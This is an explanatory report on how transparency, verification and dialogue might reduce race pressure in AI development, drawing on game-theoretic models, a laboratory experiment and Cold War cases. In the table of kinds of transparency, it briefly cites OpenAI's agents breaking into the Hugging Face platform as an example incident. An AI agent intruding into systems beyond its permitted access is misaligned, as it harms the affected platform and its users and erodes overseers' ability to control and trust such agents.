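# How transparency and dialogue between governments, AI companies and researchers can reduce race pressure

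## Race pressure, trust and transparency: the basic ideas

A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable AI models, and Chinese competitors are close behind. These frontier developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Testing a model, guarding it against theft and learning to control it take time that a developer could use to release its next model sooner. Race pressure is the incentive to give up safety for speed because a rival might get ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts race pressure among the "risk amplifiers" because it leads companies to deploy systems before they have tested them adequately, which makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

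The people under this pressure say they would rather be free of it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But work continued, and Anthropic released a new model ten days later and two more on 9 November. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*,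 by Tech Trenches, asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. No outsider saw the original start date, and none will see the day training begins. A company that slows down therefore has no easy way to show its rivals that it has.

### The parties and their fears

Developers' greatest fear is that if they slow down, their rivals won't. By Amodei's account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay is a real concession. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which Tech Trenches quotes, warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and cost it revenue. Each developer also causes this fear in the others. Anthropic has long argued that a company at the front can pull its rivals towards better practices, but the blogger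 thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that racing to the front for this purpose induces the others to race as well. Firms outside the leading group worry instead that the leaders will agree on limits that suit themselves. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation of AI models but opposes limits negotiated by the leading laboratories, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports.

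Governments fear being overtaken. President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown within two days, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a government in a race should be just as afraid of war with its rival and of humans losing control over AI. They also doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it has. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), interpreted the September calls as an attempt to keep market dominance, and pointed out that the same companies were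 accelerating their work on computing power and new models. Readers may discount the motive that a state newspaper assigns to foreign firms, but the gap between the firms' words and their visible conduct is harder to dismiss, because a rival has little else to judge by.

Researchers and evaluators depend on the parties they are supposed to check. Outside evaluators can work only with the access that developers grant them, and a developer may prefer the most lenient evaluator. A race between states also makes it much harder for safety researchers to work together across borders. Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 staff at major AI firms signed a petition in July 2026 for a mechanism to slow development.

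The public bears much of the harm when AI systems fail, yet knows the least about them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observe that buyers cannot directly judge how safe a complex model is, and that its failures often harm people who never bought it. Some of those people have begun to organise. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe Team Human, a campaign demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

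### Two structures a race can have

Whether these fears can be talked away depends on what each party stands to gain by racing. Game theorists study the question with a small table. Two developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers here are invented for illustration. In a prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | B slows | B races |
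|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have had 4 if both had slowed. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither side can gain by changing course alone. The investor Gene Munster expected the same outcome when he said of the September proposals that there was "no way these companies are going to measurably back off", according to Asianet Newsable.

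The stag hunt, which is also called the assurance game, takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while his partner chases hares comes home with nothing. Applied to the race, it differs from the table above in a single payoff, what a developer gets by racing alone:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
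| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by slowing if B slows (4 against 3), and still does best by racing if B races (2 against 0). There are two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which both slow. But they can both end up racing simply because each expects the other to race.

The payoff for racing alone might fall from 5 to 3 because a developer that loses control of its own AI suffers along with everybody else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue for this reason that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh use a model of competing firms to identify when each of the two cases applies. A firm continues regardless of its rival when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development, but when the risk is relatively high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops too.

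### What trust can and cannot do

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's slowing down. Askell and colleagues write A's four payoffs as a (both slow), b (A slows alone), c (A races alone) and d (both race). A does better by slowing when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

which rearranges to

p × (a − c) > (1 − p) × (d − b).

In the stag hunt above, a − c is 1 and d − b is 2, so the condition holds when p is greater than two thirds. A will therefore slow down if it is persuaded that B is more than 67% likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a − c is negative, so the left side can never be greater than zero and no value of p satisfies the condition. Even if A were certain that B would slow down, it would race and get the payoff of 5. Information and trust can therefore be enough to solve a stag hunt, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs.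 Regulation can do this by punishing a developer that cuts corners, and legal liability can do it by making the developer pay for the damage.

Repeated interaction can also encourage cooperation. A developer that expects to meet the same rival in many rounds may slow down now to avoid later retaliation, and Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Information matters because developers can only retaliate against breaches they notice. But repetition works badly if AI advances in sudden leaps, because the first developer to make the leap may never face another round.

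The stag hunt doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In the table above, a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to slow or to race gets 2 on average by slowing and 2.5 by racing. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), a paper on evolutionary theory that reviews these games, notes more generally that defecting is the less risky choice for players who are unsure of each other. Slowing requires less trust when a race would be worse. If the payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, the necessary p drops from two thirds to one half. Katzke and Futerman conclude that where the dangers are extreme, imperfect ways of checking on a rival would be enough.

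People disagree about which payoff table describes AI development, and much of the disagreement is about how large the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe play beats safe play in every round. When there is no risk of final loss, two players who always play unsafe also do better than two who always play safe. The players gain from cooperating on safety only when the risk that builds up over the race can exceed about 13%.

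Two parties may also see different payoffs. Trump has called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax", and anyone who believes that has no reason to expect a party that races alone to suffer. A more worried party then faces a rival that will race whatever happens. Its estimate of what the rival will do can determine whether it races too, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds one if they hold back. If they regard both outcomes as equally bad, they will build. They would wait if they put the chance of China building one below 10%.

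### Trust and its neighbours

Trust here means one party's estimate of the chance that another will do its part when it could gain by not doing so. This is the p in the inequality, and it can be high even between parties that dislike each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on their nuclear forces in 1972 while each regarded the other as its chief enemy. Each needed a reason to expect the other to comply. Executives on friendly terms may still have good reason to doubt one another's promises if their investors would reward a breach.

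Verification means checking a claim without relying on the word of the party making it. A lender who holds the deeds to a house does not need to think much about the borrower's character, and a state that can count its rival's missiles does not need to rely much on what the rival says about them. Trust is still needed for whatever the checks do not cover. Verification also supports trust, because a party that expects to be found out is more likely to keep its word, and a record of kept promises makes later promises easier to believe.

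A third meaning of "trust" is public confidence in AI products. A sales director at the software company Suse told Khaleej Times that control means "to give the trust to that AI", referring to customers who expect a product to be secure. The public could have high confidence of this kind even if every developer expected the others to cheat.

### Kinds of transparency

Transparency is how much, how soon and how reliably one party can learn what another has, does or plans. The word covers very different disclosures, with different effects on a race:

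| Content | What another party learns | Bearing on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced a developer's AI is | How close the race is |
| Conduct | What a developer is doing, above all whether it has slowed or stopped | Whether a rival is keeping its side |
| Plans | What it means to train or release, and what would make it hold back | Whether "we will if you will" is a real offer |
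| Safety practices | How it tests, secures and controls its models | Whether it is cutting corners |
| Incidents | What has gone wrong, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 | How large the common danger is |
| Technical know-how | Methods, code, or the trained model itself | How fast the recipient can advance |

The inequality above depends mainly on conduct. A could know a rival's capabilities perfectly and still not know whether the rival stopped work last week.

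A company may tell a regulator what it would never tell a competitor, so who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publicly release their safety framework, reports on each frontier model and regular reports on their overall risk. Under the same proposal, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each developer would report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. Amodei has since called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company with access like that of its employees. In a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six American companies also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters'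 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The rival is not part of these arrangements. It learns only what is public and what it can infer from an auditor's verdict, and the verdict will influence it only if it trusts the auditor. Beijing may not trust an auditor that Washington and the American companies find credible.

### Forums and diplomatic tracks

Disclosure and dialogue can each happen without much of the other. In an intergovernmental forum, such as the UN General Assembly, states are the members and make the decisions, although they may let others speak. A multi-stakeholder forum is a standing or recurring meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It includes the firms that have the technical facts and the people who would be harmed, but it usually cannot make binding decisions.

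Diplomats classify smaller talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments, so these talks can produce commitments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet private experts, commonly on the understanding that nothing said is an official position. Track 2 talks involve only private experts. The classic example is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. Track 2 participants can raise ideas that no official could risk raising, but they depend on someone to take those ideas back to a government.

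### The claim, and two doubts about it

The case for openness and inclusive discussion rests on the claim that they reduce race pressure, and the arithmetic suggests two ways they might. Reliable news of a rival's conduct can raise p, the probability a side assigns to its rival slowing, above the level at which slowing is the better choice. Shared evidence about the dangers can lower what each side expects to gain by racing alone, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Either effect would help a great deal, but openness alone does not guarantee either one.

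One objection to openness is that it can reveal a close race. Askell and colleagues argue that near-equal frontrunners cooperate less easily, because each gains more from a small dash ahead and knows the other is equally tempted. A developer that thought it was safely ahead might cut its safety work if it learned that a competitor was only weeks behind. In the tables, this news could raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 back towards 5.

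The other doubt is that inspections may expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, attribute the rarity of arms control to a tradeoff between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. An inspector confirming that a training run has stopped, for example, may also learn something about how the developer trains its models. If no method of inspection avoids this, a state may reasonably prefer to keep racing. A longer race may also leave less open to inspection, because racing itself tends to promote secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

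## Knowing how far along a rival is

Frontier developers can already learn a good deal about each other's AI. Anyone can test a model once its developer has released it, and most developers publish test scores. They can't, however, see a model that a rival has trained but not yet released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of AI firms whose research creates a shared risk of disaster, treats a firm's internal capabilities as visible to others only after a deployment lag.

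Governments could shorten the lag by making developers disclose what their best internal models can do. This would not obviously make the race safer, because it might also reveal how close the race is.

### A race that the higher score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

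A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The enmity e is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe success than its own, from 0 if it does not mind who wins to 1 if it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that both know both capabilities. The gap is the leader's capability minus the laggard's. The laggard can still win if it skips enough precautions, but its safety has to be lower than the leader's by more than the gap. If the leader has chosen safety s, the laggard has two options:

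- It can stand aside and let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake with safety just below s − gap, which is worth almost s − gap.

Standing aside is at least as good when

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − gap,

which simplifies to s ≤ gap / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing its lead, so it goes up to this limit and no further. Since safety cannot be greater than 1, the result is

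s = min(1, gap / e).

This is also the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team.

If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The laggard then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by standing aside. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, so it would gain nothing. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard would get 0.48 by standing aside and about 0.6 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With this gap, the leader can take every precaution without being overtaken only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

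The laggard never wins in this version of the race, but the closer it is, the more risk the leader takes. With enmity at 0.5, two teams that know they are 0.4 apart have a 20% chance of disaster. If they discover that the gap is really 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. In the same formula, anything that lowers enmity, such as contact between the teams, has an effect similar to widening the gap.

### Why knowing more can be worse

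Armstrong and colleagues compared three states of knowledge. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, a team knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is, so it doesn't know its own capability.

The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams tend to differ widely in capability, so a team gains little by skipping precautions, whereas skipping them decides the race when µ is small.

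Two teams with no information choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x / µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of x to the half of races it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the added risk balance, at s = µ / (2e) or 1, whichever is lower.

With private information, a team of capability c chooses s = c / (1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut the most, because they expect to be behind. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

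| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing nothing about either team's progress is never worse than knowing more. A team that thinks it is as likely to be far ahead as far behind expects little benefit from a small cut in safety, and so does its rival.

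Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on µ and on enmity. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When they are public, a disaster is likely whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close. As µ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk with private information falls to a quarter of its earlier level, while the risk with public information falls by a little less than half. At low µ and low enmity, however, publishing capabilities is safer than concealing them, as the first row shows.

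Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% with no information, from 56% to 72% with private information, and from 42% to 67% with public information.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams would be safer without information about capabilities, including their own. This result is of limited use for policy because that kind of ignorance is no longer an option. In 2013 they could plausibly argue that AI researchers had little idea of their own capabilities, but a company that trains and tests several models a year knows roughly what it can build. The practical choice is between keeping that information private and making it public, and in the model neither is always safer. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which would be a serious problem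 if the teams needed an agreement to get out of the race.

### When a lead does not guarantee victory

The model has another feature that matters a great deal: the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the payoffs of the earlier model but made winning a matter of probability. For two states, A and B, let d be A's score minus B's. Then

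chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead affects who wins the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, and the safety formulas approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness has a large effect on the most dangerous case, in which two states know that they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning goes up by x × m / 4. Each extra win is again worth s × e, and the cost is again x / 2. The balance is at s = 2 / (m × e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, this works out as follows:

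| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.2 higher | Safety of two level rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 77% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.11 | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 100% |

When luck plays a large part in who wins, rivals can know that they are equally far along and still take every precaution, because the small advantage from cutting corners isn't worth the risk of an accident.

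Revealing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut corners if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all possible gaps to find out which effect is stronger. At very low decisiveness, nobody takes risks, so information makes no difference. At moderate decisiveness, private information is the most dangerous, and publishing capabilities makes the race safer. At high decisiveness, public information can become the most dangerous, which happens at m = 6 in the example they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, and it is safer than public information over much of the range.

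The result changes because luck affects the two kinds of danger differently. With public information, most of the danger is in close races, where a small cut in safety can greatly improve a side's chance of winning. Luck quickly weakens this effect, so both sides become more careful. With private information, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and expect to face a stronger rival. Their temptation to cut safety fades more slowly as luck plays a larger part. The earlier finding that information increases danger therefore applies to races where luck matters little. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager put it in a plain-language summary, "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". Even in those races, public information is worse only if µ is large enough.

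They offered this to explain something the older model got wrong. Leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities, yet kept investing in safety. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that close rivals who knew this much about each other would drop nearly all precautions.

Nobody can directly measure m, the decisiveness of the race to advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain the participants are about the path ahead, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk so much that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and secrecy, spending and the willingness to take risks all grew.

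In 2023 the three authors put AI near the uncertain end of this scale, because experts thought that human-level systems were decades away. AI has advanced so fast since then that this is much less reassuring now. But fast progress doesn't by itself make a race decisive. If the lead keeps passing from one company to another, a small advantage at any given moment doesn't matter much. It could matter a great deal if AI systems began to do most AI research themselves, because a developer a few months ahead might then pull away for good. On this account, disclosure is most useful early in the race and most dangerous late. This makes rules hard to draft, because a disclosure requirement adopted now would probably still be in force when the race became decisive.

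The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer that is behind can also cause one by testing dangerous AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the race became riskier whatever the sides knew about their progress, because each side benefited less from its own caution.

A wide gap doesn't always reassure rivals, either. The same paper cites a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. North Korea developed nuclear weapons although it was hopelessly behind the United States, which suggests that this can happen. A disclosure that would reassure two commercial competitors could have a different effect on hostile governments.

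### What people do when they can see each other

All of these results assume players who calculate correctly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person in charge of a fictional company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward by one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by one and a half. Each round paid the player as follows:

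| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round onwards, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company that had advanced further won 100 units, or the two companies split the prize if they were level. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

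With the maximum at 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. Even so, players in this group chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the results. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% group only after seeing the first results. Those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, modestly more than the 56% in each of the other two groups.

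The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their planned tests had failed. The clearest of these findings suggests that players copy a rival's Unsafe move. In the fullest statistical model, when a player's own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplies the odds that the player chooses Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient shrinks to 0.282 and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Copying is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

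The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players who were ahead took fewer risks and players who were behind took more. If the model leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the model, it is positive. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is too confident a title, because the result depends so much on the choice of model.

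The experiment also lacked the comparison that matters most for capability transparency, a second group that could not see the rival. Every player could see the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the results can't show whether seeing these things made people more reckless. A player who sees that they have fallen behind may take more risks, but a player who can't see the rival might imagine a worse position.

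A laboratory game can show whether people respond to a rival when the rules and payoffs are fixed, and it can reveal where theorists have assumed too much. These players, for example, did not react when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. The game can't show how large the response to a rival would be in a boardroom or a defence ministry. The prize of 100 units was worth £2. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas in the models above a disaster hurts everybody, and no player had a safety team, a regulator or a shareholder to answer to. The researchers warn against interpreting their coefficients as causal effects, since each choice depends on the entire history of the game.

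The first attempt to fill the gaps with AI models, a cheap substitute for human players, is discouraging. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models that recited the rules correctly could still lose track of the score or miscalculate payoffs. Some changed their play when the researchers only relabelled the possible answers. The models' choices are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do.

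### The missile gap

Historical cases involve higher stakes, but their evidence is less clear. The best-known race that ignorance is said to have intensified is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles.

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might even be a crash effort. A later CIA history (1975) blames the long dispute that followed on "an information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs did not close until late 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exploited this gap by boasting that his factories were turning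 out missiles like sausages.

The estimates show how little anyone knew. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a secret memorandum from May of that year, lists what different agencies had predicted a year earlier for mid-1961. In September the agencies issued a new joint estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

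| Source of estimate | Date of estimate | Soviet missiles ready to launch, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1960 | 200 |
| CIA | 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy | 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Air Force, dissenting | September 1961 | About 50 launchers |

The agencies' estimates for the same country differed by a factor of four. The Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, gave the highest figure each time. The agencies knew too little to rule out such different estimates, and an organisation could keep its own until the evidence became overwhelming.

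Emery-Xu and colleagues see the missile gap as an example of private information. The Soviet Union wanted to persuade the Americans that the United States had already lost. Because it never backed up its claims, the Americans knew only that they seemed to be behind. They responded with a rapid and risky build-up, as the model predicts a weak team will. When they learned the true numbers, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

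The Soviet Union did not want to open its missile bases to outsiders. A country with four missiles gains from letting others believe it has hundreds, and would lose that advantage by opening its bases. Those who disclose voluntarily tend to have something impressive to show. If a rival's silence can mean either weakness or a secret breakthrough, a nervous government will tend to assume the breakthrough.

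The dates raise a harder problem for this account. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so nearly all of the build-up came after the correction. If ignorance had been the main cause, better information should have slowed it. Programmes that began during the scare may have been hard to stop, and the September estimate also gave Washington other reasons to worry. It projected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1963 and a capacity to add 100 or more a year after that. It also listed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. These figures don't show which of these reasons moved decision-makers.

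Fear of a rival also helped to start the atomic bomb programme, which then continued after that fear had gone. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the war. Accurate information about a rival may do the most good before anyone has committed money to a programme.

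The documents show a messier end to the missile gap than the story that has grown up around it. In WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara, who became defense secretary in January 1961, recalled that he looked into the matter at once, found a gap in America's favour, and told reporters, who rushed to get the news out. But the memorandum of May 1961 describes a review that was still unfinished, and the agencies did not agree on a sharply lower figure until September, with the Air Force still dissenting. McNamara's recollection is better evidence about why the Air Force was wrong. He thought it had made its estimate in good faith and that its error showed how little anyone knew, so a race can be explained without assuming that anyone on the American side lied.

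### Sputnik, AlphaGo and DeepSeek

A spectacular demonstration can intensify a race, just as ignorance can. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, both superpowers knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower put little emphasis on speed. Sputnik made him change his priorities, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The United States attempted a launch in December, which failed, and reached orbit at the end of January 1958, only four months after its rival. From 1964 to 1966 it spent more than 4% of the federal budget on its space agency, NASA.

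Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate close rivals with public information and the missile race to illustrate distant rivals with private information, but the two races were not so separate. The rocket that launched Sputnik was the same type as the missile tested in August, and the CIA history traces the missile gap to both events. The launches proved that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but nobody in Washington could tell from them how many missiles the Soviet Union had. That combination of certainty and ignorance may have been more alarming than either alone.

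When a developer releases an impressive AI model, its rivals can measure what the model does, but they don't know how much computing power the developer has or what it is training next. The release can therefore add to the pressure on rivals to find out, or guess, the rest.

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast these with two calmer cases, but both have other possible explanations. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without setting off a race, but it had few rivals in a position to join one. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that know they are far behind do not try to catch up. But the wide gap is only one of their reasons for restraint, since the treaty also offers them civilian nuclear technology and a state that pursued weapons would risk severe retaliation.

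Commentators have twice called an event in AI a "Sputnik moment". In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, at a match in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The dates alone can't show that AlphaGo's wins caused the plan, though people often tell the story that way. A national plan takes longer than two months to prepare, and AlphaGo had already beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The matches may have given the plan urgency and public attention.

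American alarm over DeepSeek is well documented, but its effect on the race is not. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a model that performed close to the best American reasoning models and had apparently cost far less to develop. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a single day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The most famous American investment of that month, the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, was not a response to the alarm, because it was made public on 21 January, before the alarm began. Investors sold Nvidia's shares because they feared that cheaper training would mean less spending on chips, so at least for a few days they took news of a closer race as a reason to expect a smaller build-up.

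## Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

A company that is willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have begun training bigger models since their latest releases, and the released models don't show this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei took this position at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when both favoured a joint pause. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

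Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks, then use a mathematical model to find what makes such an agreement hard. They conclude that the difficulty depends on how soon each firm learns that the other has stopped and how likely it thinks the other is to stop at all.

### When racing stops paying

The model has two firms that start with the same technology and advance it at the same steady speed, so a firm's technology level equals the time it has spent racing. Each firm can stop at any time but cannot restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

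While at least one firm is racing, a disaster can happen that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which this risk builds up, and it depends only on the leader's technology. Because the danger comes from developing new technology rather than using it, it ends once both firms have stopped, and they go on earning from what they have built.

Suppose the firms are level and one considers racing for a moment longer while the other stands still. The extra progress would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but the firm would also risk losing them all. It should continue as long as the percentage gain is greater than the chance of that loss.

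In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. When they are level, each firm's proportional gain is β + γ/2, where β is how fast better technology enlarges the prize and γ is how strongly a lead shifts market share. The hazard at technology level t is λ0 × exp(κ × t). With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ0 = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the gain stays at 0.8 while the hazard climbs from 0.2. The two meet when

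0.2 × exp(0.4 × t) = 0.8,

which gives t = ln(4) / 0.4, or about 3.47.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race never passes this level. Once the firms reach it, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice. The rival then does best by stopping too, because it would gain less from further progress than it would lose from the hazard. Neither firm then has a reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same argument works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the others to see it and stop too.

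The race also has a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. This firm gains less from each further step because it already has most of the market. Its gain is 0.3 + 1 / (exp(t) + 1), which equals the hazard at a level of about 1.9.

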